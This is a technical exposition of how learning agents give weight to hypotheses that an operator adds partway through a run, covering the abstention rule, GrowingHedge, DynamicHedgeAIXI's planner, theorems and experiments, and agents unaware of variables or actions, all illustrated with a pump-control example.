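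Sterkenburg and de Heide's repair stops old data from affecting a new hypothesis's starting weight. The agent multiplies together the probabilities it gave to each outcome at the time, and uses the product as the new hypothesis's likelihood for the whole record. This likelihood equals the agent's own, so the hypothesis's posterior on arrival equals its prior. From the next hour onwards, the agent scores the hypothesis by what it predicts.

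The repaired agent, called *forward-looking*, also keeps the catch-all's limited reserve of prior. Suppose the reserve is one half and each newcomer takes half of what is left. The first newcomer gets 1/4 of the total prior and the incumbents have 1/2, so the newcomer's entry weight is 1/3. The next two newcomers have entry weights of 1/7 and 1/15. The original hypotheses keep 2/3 of their initial belief after the first arrival, 4/7 after the second and 8/15 after the third. This fraction never drops below one half, however many newcomers follow.

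In general, if the reserve is τ, the fraction never drops below 1 − τ. The true hypothesis therefore keeps a fixed share, which the hybrid did not guarantee. From the moment it joins the class, the agent's actual predictions assign the data at least (1 − τ) × b times the probability that the true hypothesis assigns them, where b is the agent's belief in it at that moment, so convergence follows. In log loss, a reserve of one half means that an endless stream of bad newcomers can add at most ln 2, or about 0.69, to the upper bound on the agent's regret.

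Sterkenburg and de Heide also prove convergence for a cruder repair, which caps the total entry weight that new hypotheses can ever receive and the weight of any single one. They regard this version as a technical device, but think the forward-looking one makes sense independently of the proof. The forward-looking version reflects the intuition that nobody can test a hypothesis before someone has stated it.

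Their theorem covers only the agent's prediction of the next outcome. They conjecture that longer-range predictions also converge, but have no proof, even for a fixed number of steps ahead. This gap matters for the pump agent, which plans by comparing the expected reward of policies over ten hours.

### The abstention rule and GrowingHedge

The idea behind the repair comes from *prediction with expert advice*, a branch of machine learning in which a learner combines forecasts from several sources, called experts, into its own forecast. The theory bounds the learner's regret on any sequence of outcomes, without assuming that any expert is right or that the data follow a probability law. An operator's hypotheses can serve as experts because each gives a forecast every hour.

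The standard method is *Hedge*. It gives each expert a weight of π × e^(−ηL), where π is the expert's prior weight, L is its total loss so far and η is a learning rate that controls how strongly losses affect the weights. With log loss and η = 1, Hedge is the same as Bayesian updating, so its regret relative to an expert is at most ln(1/π), as for any Bayesian mixture.

Mourtada and Maillard (2017), in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, adapt Hedge to experts who join along the way. They build on 1997 work by Yoav Freund and colleagues on *specialists*, experts who make forecasts only some of the time. To score a specialist, the learner needs to fill in a forecast for each round in which the specialist was silent. In 2009, Alexey Chernov and Vladimir Vovk proposed using the learner's own forecast. That forecast is itself an average that includes the specialist, but only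 one value satisfies the definition, the weighted average over the experts who did make forecasts. The silent specialist therefore has no influence on the result. Mourtada and Maillard call this the "abstention trick", and this section uses the name *abstention rule*.

An expert who joins late can be treated as a specialist who was silent until then. In Mourtada and Maillard's algorithm *GrowingHedge*, the newcomer therefore starts with a weight of π × e^(−ηL), where L is here the learner's own total loss. Sterkenburg and de Heide point out that, for log loss, this treats past data the same way as the forward-looking agent does. They write that they borrowed the idea from online learning, citing both Chernov and Vovk and Mourtada and Maillard.

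We can use this rule to calculate an entry weight for the pump agent, which uses log loss and a learning rate of 1. Suppose the agent starts with two hypotheses and every hypothesis has the same prior weight, 1.

1. At the start, the weights add up to 2.
2. After each hour, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability which that hypothesis gave to the outcome. The total shrinks by the weighted average of these probabilities. This average is the probability that the mixture gave to the outcome, so after any number of hours the total is 2 × e^(−L), where L is the agent's own loss.
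3. The newcomer arrives with a weight of e^(−L), which brings the total to 3 × e^(−L). Its share is 1/3.

The same steps give every later hypothesis a starting share of 1/N, where N is the number of hypotheses so far, including the new one. The agent's loss cancels out, so this share doesn't depend on how well the existing hypotheses have predicted. The formula requires equal prior weights and no removals, so an agent that discards hypotheses needs a different calculation. For some other measures of loss, such as squared error, the abstention rule can give the new hypothesis more than 1/N.

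GrowingHedge limits the agent's regret against each hypothesis from the hour in which that hypothesis arrives. With log loss and a learning rate of 1, the limit is

ln(sum of all prior weights so far / prior weight of this hypothesis)

With equal prior weights, the limit on excess log loss is the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. From hour twenty-one onwards, the pump agent's total log loss can exceed that of the 0.8 model by at most ln 3, or 1.10, as long as nobody adds a fourth hypothesis. With a hundred hypotheses the limit is 4.6. The operator doesn't have to say in advance how many hypotheses there will be or when they will come, and the agent's computation per hour grows only in proportion to their number. The guarantee starts when the new hypothesis arrives. Doing well against an old model that becomes useful again requires a different algorithm.

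### The pump at hour twenty

| How the agent treats the twenty hours | Belief in the 0.8 model | Belief in a list of the twenty outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Bayes' rule | 0 | 0 |
| Full credit | 0.98, from an equal prior | Over 0.999, even from a prior of 0.001 |
| Full credit with a charge for length | 0.69, with a charge of 4.4 bits | 0.50, with a charge of 20 bits |
| Abstention rule with equal weights | 0.33 | 0.33 |

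Each figure is for adding that one hypothesis to the original two models. The abstention rule gives the list as much belief as the 0.8 model because the rule does not use what either one implies about the past. The rule's protection comes later, when the list's predictions are tested. If the list predicts certain failure in hour twenty-one and the level stays in band, belief in the list drops to zero after that hour. The same would happen under full credit, but the agent would have entered the hour almost certain of a failure and might have shut down a working pump.

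The abstention rule delays acceptance of the 0.8 model. If the true rate is 0.8, the evidence favours that model over the 0.5 model by 0.19 nats per hour, and belief in it needs about 24 hours on the main pump to climb from 0.33 to 0.98. Twenty of those hours replace the record that the agent chose not to count, and the rest make up for a lower starting point. Under full credit the 0.8 model began with the same belief as the 0.5 model. Under the abstention rule it begins at odds of one to two relative to the 0.5 model, which by hour twenty has gained nearly all the belief once assigned to the 0.3 model.

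If a late hypothesis is wrong, giving it full credit means the agent takes longer to abandon it. Suppose the sixteen good hours were luck, the pump's true rate is 0.5, and the operator took 0.8 from the log. An agent that gave full credit then needs about 17 hours for its belief in the 0.8 model to fall from 0.98 to one half. If the agent had used the abstention rule, its belief would never have risen above one half, although a few more lucky hours could push it higher.

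These losses are of similar size, so the better choice depends on whether the 0.8 came from the data sheet or from the log. If it came from the data sheet, the twenty hours are a fair test. In an intermediate case, the operator had seen only the first ten hours when proposing the model, and each half of the record contains eight good hours. The agent could then apply the abstention rule to the first half and score the model normally on the second, which gives the model a belief of 0.78. This requires knowing what the operator had seen. If the agent doesn't know, the abstention rule is the safer default, because the operator can't raise the entry weight by fitting the model more closely to the log.

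### Equal shares or a shrinking reserve

The abstention rule determines how past observations count, but not how much prior weight each new hypothesis should have. The forward-looking agent assigns different prior weights from an agent that weights all hypotheses equally, and the difference grows with the number of hypotheses.

With equal weights, the entry weights are 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. The two original models keep 2/3 of their belief after one arrival, 1/2 after two and 2/5 after three. Once there are N hypotheses in total, they keep 2/N, which falls towards zero as N grows. Sterkenburg and de Heide's proof requires this share to stay above some fixed positive number, so it doesn't cover an agent that goes on admitting newcomers at 1/N for ever. But that agent's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, so if the operator adds at most one per hour, the average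 excess loss per hour still shrinks towards zero. This guarantee is weaker because it allows occasional bad predictions indefinitely.

A limited reserve has the opposite drawback. Earman worried that later theories would get priors too small to give them "much of a fighting chance". Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid the problem by leaving τ without a definite value, but the forward-looking agent has to assign one, and they concede that the worry returns once τ has a definite value.

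In the pump example, suppose the 0.8 model is the hundredth hypothesis instead of the third, and the other 99 all predict 0.5. With equal weights, it starts with 1/100 of the agent's belief and needs about 24 hours to reach half. If the agent instead reserves half of its belief for newcomers and gives each one half of what remains in the reserve, the model needs about 356 hours. The wait falls to about 51 hours if the i-th newcomer gets 1/(i × (i + 1)) of the original reserve, because these shares shrink more slowly. They also add up to 1, so the convergence theorem still applies. For an agent that expects hundreds of proposals, waiting 51 hours instead of 24 seems reasonable in exchange for the stronger guarantee.

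Mourtada and Maillard suggest another schedule, which gives a hypothesis that arrives alone in hour t a prior weight of 1/t. Its regret limit after T hours is ln t + ln(1 + ln T), regardless of how many others arrive later. For a model that joins in hour twenty-one, the limit is 5.1 after a thousand hours. Equal weights give a lower limit as long as the class has fewer than about 166 members, so the 1/t schedule helps only with a very active operator. The 1/t schedule also makes the 0.8 model enter at 1/22 instead of 1/3. None of these schedules takes into account the content of the new hypotheses, so an operator who submits many near-identical models can still give a large share of the belief to what is really one idea.

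The two guarantees also don't cover the agent's choice of actions, because both concern an agent that only predicts. When the 0.8 model enters with a weight of one third, the pump agent rates the main pump and the backup about equally. If it picks the backup, its belief in the 0.8 model stays at one third, because all its models agree about the backup. Its regret in log loss then doesn't grow, even though it is running the worse pump.

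## DynamicHedgeAIXI, an agent that plans with models its operator adds

A rule for entry weights lets an agent combine forecasts from old and new models, but does not determine its actions. Yang-Zhao and colleagues built a planner around such a rule and called the agent DynamicHedgeAIXI. Their paper appeared in March 2024 in the proceedings of AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference.

DynamicHedgeAIXI belongs to a series of programs that approximate AIXI, the ideal agent that no computer can run. Joel Veness and colleagues published the first practical one in 2011, whose models used only the most recent steps of the history. In *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022) introduced Φ-AIXI-CTW, whose models instead use predicates that can depend on any part of the history. Φ-AIXI-CTW chose its predicates at the start and kept them. DynamicHedgeAIXI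 can accept new models while it runs and drop old ones to make room.

### From predicates to states

Each model in DynamicHedgeAIXI has a list of predicates, which are yes-or-no questions, and its *state* is the string of current answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose the pump's operator supplies "Is it below 5 °C?" and "Is the left valve open?" In a cold hour with the left valve shut, the state is 10. Two predicates allow four states, and twenty allow about a million.

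The model predicts the next state and reward from only the present state and the action. This is a big simplification, but a single predicate, such as "Has the valve opened more than six times this week?", can cover a long stretch of the past. Yang-Zhao and colleagues write their predicates in a formal logic that can also draw on background knowledge, such as a map of the pipes.

The model learns its probabilities by counting. If *a* of the *n* hours spent in some state were good, it estimates the probability of a good hour there as (*a* + ½)/(*n* + 1). The added half keeps the estimate away from 0 and 1 while there is little data. Suppose two of the pump's five recorded cold hours were good, and fourteen of its fifteen recorded warm hours were good. The estimates are then 0.42 for cold hours and 0.91 for warm ones.

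### Mixing every model that the predicates allow

An operator who supplies twenty predicates rarely knows which of them matter. A model that used all twenty would spread its data over about a million states, most of which the agent would never visit. The program therefore also considers models that use fewer predicates.

It arranges the predicates in a fixed order as a tree, testing the first at the root, the second on each of the root's two branches, and so on. Any branch can stop early and keep a single count for all the hours that reach it. Each way of cutting the tree back is a separate model. With two predicates there are five: test neither, test only the first, test the second only after a "yes", test it only after a "no", or always test both. Yang-Zhao and colleagues give the number of models for D predicates as 2^(2^D), which would be sixteen for two predicates, so their formula overstates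 the count for a fixed order. The correct number still grows very quickly, and for twenty predicates it has more than 185,000 digits.

*Context tree weighting*, a method from data compression, averages over all these models without listing them. At each node, the program stores the probability that the node's own count gives to the data that reached it. It averages this with the product of the mixture probabilities of the two branches below to get the node's own mixture probability. At the root, the result equals a weighted average over every possible cut of the tree, with larger priors for smaller trees. A new hour affects only the nodes on one path from the root to the bottom, so the work per prediction grows in proportion to D.

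The single predicate "Is it below 5 °C?" yields two models, one that ignores temperature and one that uses it, each with a prior of one half. The first gives the twenty recorded hours a probability of about 0.0000079, and the second gives them 0.000058. The posterior probability of the model that uses temperature is therefore 0.88, and the mixture gives a probability of 0.46 that the next cold hour will be good and 0.89 that the next warm one will be. If ten hours had been cold and ten warm, with eight good hours in each group, the posterior probability of that model would have fallen to 0.25, so the method automatically lowers the weight of a useless predicate.

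A single tree predicts only a yes or no, so the program writes the next state and reward in binary and uses a separate tree to predict each digit. Each tree takes as input the current state, the action and the digits already predicted. Yang-Zhao and colleagues call the whole structure Φ-BCTW. DynamicHedgeAIXI treats one such structure, with all the models inside it, as one hypothesis with one weight, so an operator who submits a list of predicates adds a very large family of models as a single hypothesis.

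The agent averages the forecasts of different structures but does not combine their predicates. Suppose the level drops only when it is cold and the left valve is open. One structure has the temperature predicate and another has the valve predicate. No weighted average of their forecasts expresses the joint rule, so the operator has to submit a third structure with both predicates.

### One cycle of the agent

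At each step, DynamicHedgeAIXI does the following.

1. Each model estimates the value of every available action by Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates possible futures up to the horizon, tries promising actions more often, and averages the rewards.
2. The agent averages these estimates by weight and takes the action with the highest average. Early in a run it often takes a random action instead, in order to explore.
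3. The agent receives an observation and a reward, and each model works out its new state.
4. The agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to the reward, which is the usual update by log loss.

In step 2 the agent averages its models' values, whereas AIXI averages their predictions and then plans, so the two can choose differently. Suppose the agent can open a valve box, which gives no reward, and then turn one of two valves inside. One model predicts a reward of 1 for the left valve and 0 for the right, the other predicts the opposite, and both have equal weight. Under each model, opening the box is worth 1, because the agent would then turn the valve that the model predicts will give the reward. The agent therefore prefers opening the box to a safe plan worth 0.7. Once the box is open, however, it has to choose a valve without knowing which model is right,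 and can expect only 0.5. AIXI would have valued opening the box at 0.5 and taken the safe plan.

Step 4 scores models on the reward alone. Models with different predicates have different states, so their success at predicting states is hard to compare. Yang-Zhao and colleagues also want to avoid favouring models that are good at predicting details irrelevant to reward.

But the algorithm scores each model's reward prediction after the model has received its new state, which can reveal the reward. Suppose two models both include the question "Is the level in band?", and one adds a question about temperature while the other adds a useless one. The pump's reward is 1 exactly when the level is in band, so both models soon predict the reward almost perfectly and neither scores better than the other. Only the model with the temperature question can predict that the level will probably be out of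 band in the next cold hour, and the agent needs that prediction to plan. Making it doesn't raise the model's score, so an operator who supplied the temperature question might see little difference. Scoring the prediction each model makes before it receives the new state would distinguish the two.

### Dropping old models

GrowingHedge, the algorithm Yang-Zhao and colleagues started from, keeps every hypothesis forever. This takes too much computation for a planner, because each model has to run its own simulations at every step. Their modified version, *DynamicHedge*, allows the agent to remove a model when a new one arrives. If a removed model becomes useful again, for example because a second winter begins, the operator has to resubmit it as a new model.

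Under the abstention rule, the newcomer gets weight e^(−L), where L is the agent's total log loss so far. If the removed models had almost no weight, the newcomer's share of the agent's belief shrinks with every replacement, rather than staying at a tenth, even in an agent that always holds ten equally weighted models.

Suppose the agent starts with ten models, each with a weight of 1. After any number of steps, their weights add up to 10 × e^(−L). Removing a model with almost no weight barely changes this total, and its replacement enters with a weight of e^(−L), so the replacement's share is about 1/11. The second replacement's share is about 1/12 and the twentieth's about 1/30. The shares shrink because the weight that each removed model lost went to the remaining models, which keep it.

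Starting a new model with a 1/30 share of the belief slows the agent down a little. If a pump's true success rate is 0.8 and all the existing models predict 0.5, a new model that predicts 0.8 needs about 17 hours to grow from a 1/30 share to half, compared with about 11 hours from 1/10. The new model's starting share is larger if the agent removes models that still have substantial weight, but it can't exceed 1/10 as long as the agent always removes the model with the lowest weight.

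### What the theorems bound

Yang-Zhao and colleagues compare the agent with a sequence of models that switches from one to another over time. They call a sequence *admissible* if every switch goes to a model that has just arrived. At each step they take the agent's estimate of value, subtract the value according to the model then current in the sequence, and square the difference. Their Theorem 2 limits the expected total of these squares to

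2 × H³ × r² × ln(1/w)

Here H is the horizon, r is the maximum reward per step, and w is the product of the entry shares of the models in the sequence. For this purpose, a share is a fraction of the weight of all the models that the agent ever holds. Theorem 3 replaces w with quantities that are easier to count. If the sequence switches k times and the agent holds N different models over the whole run, the limit is

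4 × k × H³ × r² × ln N

The proof divides the run into segments without a switch. It treats absent models as if their predictions matched the agent's, so that a single mixture covers the whole run. A standard inequality bounds the squared error in value by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the right model's predictions and the mixture's over the next H steps. These H-step windows overlap, so each step counts up to H times, which adds another factor of H. The proof bounds the total divergence within a segment by the logarithm of one over the right model's weight at the segment's start, and sums these bounds over the segments.

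With a horizon of 10, a maximum reward of 1, 20 switches and 30 models, Theorem 3 limits the total squared error to about 272,000. Over 100,000 steps, that allows an average squared error of 2.7, or a typical error of about 1.65 on a scale from 0 to 10. Since no squared error on that scale can exceed 100, the theorem rules nothing out for roughly the first 2,700 steps. It guarantees a typical error of 0.1 only after 27 million steps, and only if the switching stops. If a switch occurs every 5,000 steps indefinitely, the permitted typical error never shrinks.

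Theorem 3 can't be right when there are no switches. With k = 0 its limit is zero, so the agent's estimates would have to be perfect from the first step. But a pump agent that gives equal belief to success rates of 0.5 and 0.3 expects four good hours in ten, and if the 0.5 model is true the correct figure is five. The proof adds up only k terms, although a run with k switches has k + 1 segments and Theorem 2 multiplies k + 1 entry shares. Mourtada and Maillard's corresponding result for prediction has the factor k + 1. Correcting this raises the limit in the example to about 286,000. The proof also uses a lower limit of 1/N² for each entry share, but with log loss the share is exactly 1/N, and using that value would halve the limit to about 143,000.

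The way the agent scores its models causes a more serious problem. For example, two fixed models might both use the answer to "Is the level in band?" as their state, and both correctly predict a reward of 1 when it is. One gives the level a 0.8 probability of being in band next hour, which is correct, and the other gives it 0.5. Given the new state, both predict the reward perfectly, so their weights stay at one half forever. The agent therefore predicts 6.5 in-band hours in the next ten instead of the correct 8, which adds 2.25 to the total squared error every hour. Theorem 2 limits this total to 2 × 1,000 × ln 2, or about 1,386, and the agent exceeds that after roughly 616 hours. The gap in the proof seems to be in the step that limits the divergence within a segment. That step works for a mixture that learns from everything it predicts, but this agent's weights respond only to rewards.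 The theorem needs a further condition or a different score.

Even a repaired theorem would cover only estimates of value, not the reward the agent earns. It would apply whatever policies the models use to look ahead, so the limit would be the same if every model's policy were to run the worse pump.

Both theorems also take the expectation over histories that the comparison sequence itself generates. In effect, Yang-Zhao and colleagues assume that the operator has supplied the true model and immediately supplies the new one whenever the world changes. This is again the realizability assumption, extended to a changing world. An operator who supplies the best of several wrong models gets no guarantee about value, although the agent's regret in predicting rewards is still at most ln N on any data.

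The restriction to newcomers matters whenever old conditions come back. If the operator adds a winter model in December and a summer model in June, switching to the summer model is admissible, but returning to the winter model the following December is not. Mourtada and Maillard's *GrowingMarkovHedge* handles such returns by moving a small, shrinking fraction of belief back to all the models at every step, so that none of them falls too low. Against a sequence with k switches, including k₁ returns to old models, its regret in log loss is at most (k + 1) ln N + (k₁ + 1) ln T after T steps with N models. With 20 switches, including five returns, 30 models and 100,000 steps, the limit is about 140, roughly double the limit for an agent that only has to follow switches to newcomers. Yang-Zhao and colleagues did not build on this version, which has no provision for dropping models.

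### A simulated operator

The operator in the experiments was a program. For each task, Yang-Zhao and colleagues prepared a set of informative predicates and a set of uninformative ones, which were either random digits or informative predicates with noise added. Every 4,000 steps, the program drew predicates from both sets and used them to build a new model, which replaced the model with the lowest weight. The share drawn from the informative set started at 5% and rose by 5 percentage points each time, so the operator's suggestions improved on average.

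The program trained each new model on the preceding 4,000 steps before adding it, which filled in the model's counts, although the abstention rule gave the model no credit for fitting that data. Training on old data while giving no credit for it is sensible, because when an expert supplies only questions, the probabilities have to come from the record.

| Task | Predicates per model | Informative ones at a 50% share | Horizon | Simulated futures per step |
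|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 2 | 1 | 4 | 40 |
| Taxi | 17 | 8 | 14 | 50 |
| Epidemic control | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The agent held at most ten models in each task. In rock-paper-scissors, it plays a biased opponent that repeats rock after winning with it. In the taxi task, the agent drives around a two-by-five grid, collects a passenger from one corner and delivers them to another. It earns 100 for a delivery and loses 1 for hitting a wall. Yang-Zhao and colleagues shrank the grid from the usual five-by-five version, which has internal walls, to shorten the planning horizon.

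In the epidemic task, a disease spreads over a network of 1,133 people and 5,451 links, taken from records of who emailed whom. Each person is susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, and has one of three levels of immunity, so the network has more than 10^1,222 possible states. A susceptible, unvaccinated person with three infectious contacts becomes exposed with probability 0.49 at each step. The agent sees only test results, which are missing for most healthy people.

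The agent can do nothing, vaccinate a fifth of the population, or quarantine a chosen share of the people most central in the network. It loses 1 point for every positive test and also loses points for its actions. If it ends the epidemic, it earns 2 points for every person, or 2,266 in total.

A typical informative predicate in this task places the observed infection rate in one of 32 equal ranges, writes the number of the range in binary and checks whether a particular digit is 1. The first digit shows whether the rate is in the upper half of the scale, but later digits make sense only in combination. A doctor would not ask questions like these. The agent also starts with the map of contacts and the general form of the disease model, but not its parameters. Yang-Zhao and colleagues expect specialists to supply this information in real use.

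### What the comparisons isolate

Yang-Zhao and colleagues compared DynamicHedgeAIXI with three other methods, running each method with five random seeds. U-Tree and PARSS-DT each grow a single decision tree and split a state in two when a predicate makes enough difference to the values of actions. U-Tree judges the difference with a statistical test, and PARSS-DT uses a threshold. Both could use the uninformative predicates and any informative ones that had become available. The third method, HedgeAIXI, is the same as DynamicHedgeAIXI except that a new model inherits the weight of the model it replaces.

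DynamicHedgeAIXI and HedgeAIXI did far better than the two tree methods on the taxi and epidemic tasks. Yang-Zhao and colleagues suggest that these tasks need many predicates at once, whereas the tree methods consider one split at a time. For example, if the level stays in band when both valves are open or both are shut, neither valve's position alone helps predict the level, so a method that tests them one at a time may never split on either.

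That result is weak evidence about the effect of adding models during a run. In the 2022 experiments, Yang-Zhao and colleagues gave U-Tree and PARSS-DT a full set of predicates from the start, and both still did poorly on the taxi and epidemic tasks. Both methods would probably have lost in 2024 whatever rule the agent used for newly added models.

The comparison with HedgeAIXI does test the entry weight, because the two agents differ only in that weight. Both learned little at first, when their models were mostly useless, and improved as better ones were added. DynamicHedgeAIXI improved sooner, especially on the taxi task, because a good new model gains belief faster when it starts with a larger share. In the pump example, a new 0.8 model needs about 72 hours to reach one half if it inherits a millionth of the belief, but 17 hours if it starts with 1/30.

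HedgeAIXI is a weak baseline, however, because it always gives a new model the weight of the worst model in the class. Beating it shows that 1/N is a better starting weight than the worst model's, but not that 1/N is better than a fixed weight of one tenth or a weight that gives the new model full credit for how well it predicts earlier data. The simulated operator's proposals also improve over time, which favours any rule that gives new models more weight. If the proposals had got worse, HedgeAIXI's low starting weights would have protected it.

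On rock-paper-scissors, U-Tree was steadier than either mixture, although DynamicHedgeAIXI eventually reached the best possible play. U-Tree quickly found the two splits it needed and made no others. DynamicHedgeAIXI kept assigning some belief to each new model, and Yang-Zhao and colleagues think this caused its early instability.

The schedule may have contributed too. Each model has two predicates, and the number of informative ones is rounded down, so no new model has even one of them until about step 36,000, and none is certain to have both until about step 76,000. U-Tree can combine two informative predicates that arrive in separate models, but DynamicHedgeAIXI needs a single model that contains both.

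Yang-Zhao and colleagues also plot the models' weights between steps 40,000 and 60,000 of one epidemic run. The leading model's weight drops whenever a new model enters, and weight then shifts quickly to the best predictor. About five new models arrived in this period, and two of them took the lead. According to the schedule, the share of informative predicates in the new models rose from just over half to about four fifths, so a larger share did not guarantee a better model.

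The plot shows how the agent weighs models, but not how well it acts on them. According to the listed settings, the probability of a random action starts at 0.9999 in this task and falls by a millionth of its value at each step, so it would still have been about 0.95 in the period shown. Random actions give the models varied data, which makes them easier to tell apart. An agent that mostly follows its own estimates gets less varied data, so its weights might settle more slowly or on a worse model.

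### The burden on the expert

Yang-Zhao and colleagues call "the transfer of a huge burden of learning to the human expert" a key limitation of their approach. Matching the experiments' twenty replacements with twenty predicates each would require a person to fill 400 places with predicates that are written in a formal logic and work well together. If each step took an hour, as with the pump, new models would arrive five and a half months apart, and the operator's models would take more than eight years to become fully informative.

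The proposed remedy is to let a program choose the predicates by applying the selection method from the 2022 paper to small batches of recent data. The method draws small random sets of predicates. For each possible reward, it works out which combinations of predicate values make that reward unusually likely, then deletes any predicate whose value never changes the result. A predicate goes into the model if it survives in most of the sets that included it.

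In the 2022 epidemic experiments, the method chose from 1,489 candidate predicates and mostly kept those about the infection rate and how fast it was changing. The agent learned plausible strategies, relying on quarantine when vaccines were weak and mostly vaccinating when they were strong. When random forests, a standard selection method, chose the predicates instead, the agent's performance did not improve.

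The method also kept a handful of apparently random predicates about past sequences of actions. This is unsurprising because 500 draws of eight predicates from 1,489 include each one fewer than three times on average, so a useless predicate can be kept by luck and a useful one may never be drawn.

Choosing well from a list of questions doesn't help if the right one is missing. In the epidemic task, a third vaccination does nothing for a person who has already had two. The 2022 agent never learned this and kept giving useless doses that lowered its reward. Yang-Zhao and colleagues explain that the relationship is hard to learn from data alone and that the 1,489 predicates didn't contain enough information to isolate it. They expected better domain knowledge to solve the problem. An operator could supply that knowledge by adding the question "Has this group already had two vaccinations?" for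 each group of people.

The experiments therefore suggest that a program could generate and filter thousands of routine predicates while the human watches for behaviour that makes no sense and supplies the question that would have prevented it. The 2024 paper also points to research on *predicate invention*, in which programs construct new predicates instead of choosing from a list. Nobody seems to have tested either approach with DynamicHedgeAIXI.

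### Later use of the agent

*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) reuses DynamicHedgeAIXI in a survey of ways to make agents pay for the harm they cause one another. In the paper's design, each agent reports how much it values every possible joint action. A central mechanism picks the joint action with the highest total value and charges each agent for the value the others lose because of its participation. To take part, DynamicHedgeAIXI must submit its weighted value estimates to the mechanism instead of acting on them, and its models must predict payments as well as rewards, with log loss covering both.

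Agents that learn about each other can settle into stable behaviour if each assigns some probability to what the others are really doing. Ng and colleagues argue that regularly adding new models gives this condition a realistic chance of being met. They also mention that the new models could come from a program that constructs features, with no human involved.

In a footnote to the survey, Ng and colleagues write that a learning rate of 1, the Bayesian choice, is best if the true environment is in the model class. If it may not be, they advise lowering the rate over time to avoid pathological behaviour. The original 2024 agent used a rate of 1 throughout, although operators add models because the existing ones are probably wrong. The limit on its regret in predicting rewards still holds at that rate.

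The survey does not test DynamicHedgeAIXI. Its experiments on trading pollution permits use two simpler agents that learn action values directly and have no models that an operator could add to. No later test of DynamicHedgeAIXI appears to have been published, and the 2024 experiments did not include a human operator.

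## Hypotheses that introduce new concepts or new actions

The predicates given to DynamicHedgeAIXI were all questions about the history. "Is it below 5 °C?" may be new to the pump agent, but the agent can answer it for every past hour if the log contains thermometer readings. An operator might instead say that the pump fails when grit gets into the inlet, but the log has no data on grit. Or the operator might mention a bypass valve that the agent has no command for.

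This agent is *unaware* of grit and of the bypass. If it were only unsure about them, it could assign probabilities to claims about them and look for evidence, but it has no such claims to consider. However many models it holds, none includes grit, because they all use only variables the agent already has.

The effect of grit looks like chance to such an agent. Suppose a quarter of all hours are gritty, and the level stays in band with probability 0.95 in a clean hour and 0.35 in a gritty one, for an average of 0.8. The agent's 0.8 model is right about the average, so more data of the same kind will only confirm it.

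### Why exploring may not be enough

Agents usually discover unfamiliar states by trying actions that lead to them, but trying known actions doesn't reveal ones the agent doesn't know it has. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, study this problem in Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. They add an "explore" action, which leaves the state unchanged and may reveal a new action. A video-game player who tries odd combinations of keys is exploring in this sense.

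Whether exploring succeeds depends on D(t), the probability that the t-th attempt reveals the one remaining hidden action if all earlier attempts failed. If the agent tests candidates at random from a finite list, D(t) is constant and the agent will eventually find the action. In a search for a mathematical proof, each failure may make success less likely. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which D(t) = 1/(t + 1)², so the first attempt succeeds with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 1/9. The probability that the first t attempts all fail is

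(t + 2) / (2(t + 1))

The probability that the agent has still found nothing is 0.75 after one attempt, 0.545 after ten and 0.5005 after a thousand. It approaches one half, so the probability that the agent would explore forever and find nothing is exactly one half. This holds even if the agent knows that the action exists and what reward it brings.

In general, whether an algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behaviour depends on the sum of D(t) over all attempts. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can. If the sum is infinite, their algorithm URMAX eventually reaches near-optimal behaviour, but it can take exponentially long if the sum grows very slowly. They conclude that in such cases human engineers have to design a robot's actions. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) extends the approach to continuous movement, such as flying a helicopter,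 where only a few of the possible actions are useful.

An operator who mentions the bypass valve saves the agent this search. The framework assumes the agent suspects that it doesn't know about some actions, but it has no equivalent for a missing variable. The pump agent could run the pump for years without adding a column for grit to its log.

### The farmer and the fungus

In *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning*, Innes, Lascarides and colleagues (2018) built an agent that learns about missing variables and missing actions from an expert. In their main example, the agent grows barley, choosing a grain and an amount of fertiliser each season. After several harvests it has learned what seem to be the best choices, but then many of the crops come out deformed. A neighbour explains that the crops are infected with a fungus that spreads in hot weather, and that fungicide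 would protect them. The agent has to add a variable and an action, work out how both relate to what it has already learned, and revise its estimate of what earns reward.

The agent represents the problem as a *decision network*, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The network contains actions, conditions the agent observes before it acts, and outcomes it observes afterwards. Each condition or outcome has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes, called its *parents*. The reward depends on some of these variables. Every season is a separate problem with one decision, so the agent doesn't have to plan ahead.

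The agent starts with eight of the 18 variables in the true barley network. These include soil type and rainfall but not temperature, and in the agent's initial model only yield and protein affect the reward. With one of the two grains, fungus occurs in a hot season with probability 0.5, or 0.04 if the farmer applies fungicide. In a field with plenty of crops and no weeds or insects, fungus reduces the probability of a high yield from 0.95 to 0.5. It also directly reduces the reward by 10 points, on a scale from −20 to 20.

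Innes and colleagues require every revision to satisfy two principles. *Consistency* means that the network has no causal loops, its probabilities obey the usual laws and each state has a single reward. *Satisfaction* means that the network allows everything the evidence has shown to be possible, however rarely it happens. Two further principles are defaults that evidence can override. Under *minimality*, the agent prefers the simplest network that accounts for the evidence, and under *conservativity*, it changes the network as little as possible.

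### How advice reveals a gap

The expert in the experiments is a program that knows the true network. It sometimes advises the agent without being asked, for example by saying that it would have been better to apply pesticide and not use fertiliser "in the current circumstances". By default, it does this only if more than 50 steps have passed since its last advice and over 90% of the agent's actions since then were worse than the best available. Each message contains at most one term that may be new to the agent, because the number of possible causal structures grows extremely fast with the number of new variables.

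This limit makes the advice ambiguous. The expert means all the circumstances, including temperature, but the agent takes the phrase to cover only the variables it knows. Suppose the pump's operator recommends opening the bypass on Monday and leaving it shut on Tuesday, though the agent's readings are the same on both days. An agent that trusts the operator can conclude that some condition it doesn't know about has changed. Innes and colleagues' agent responds to such a conflict by asking what was different.

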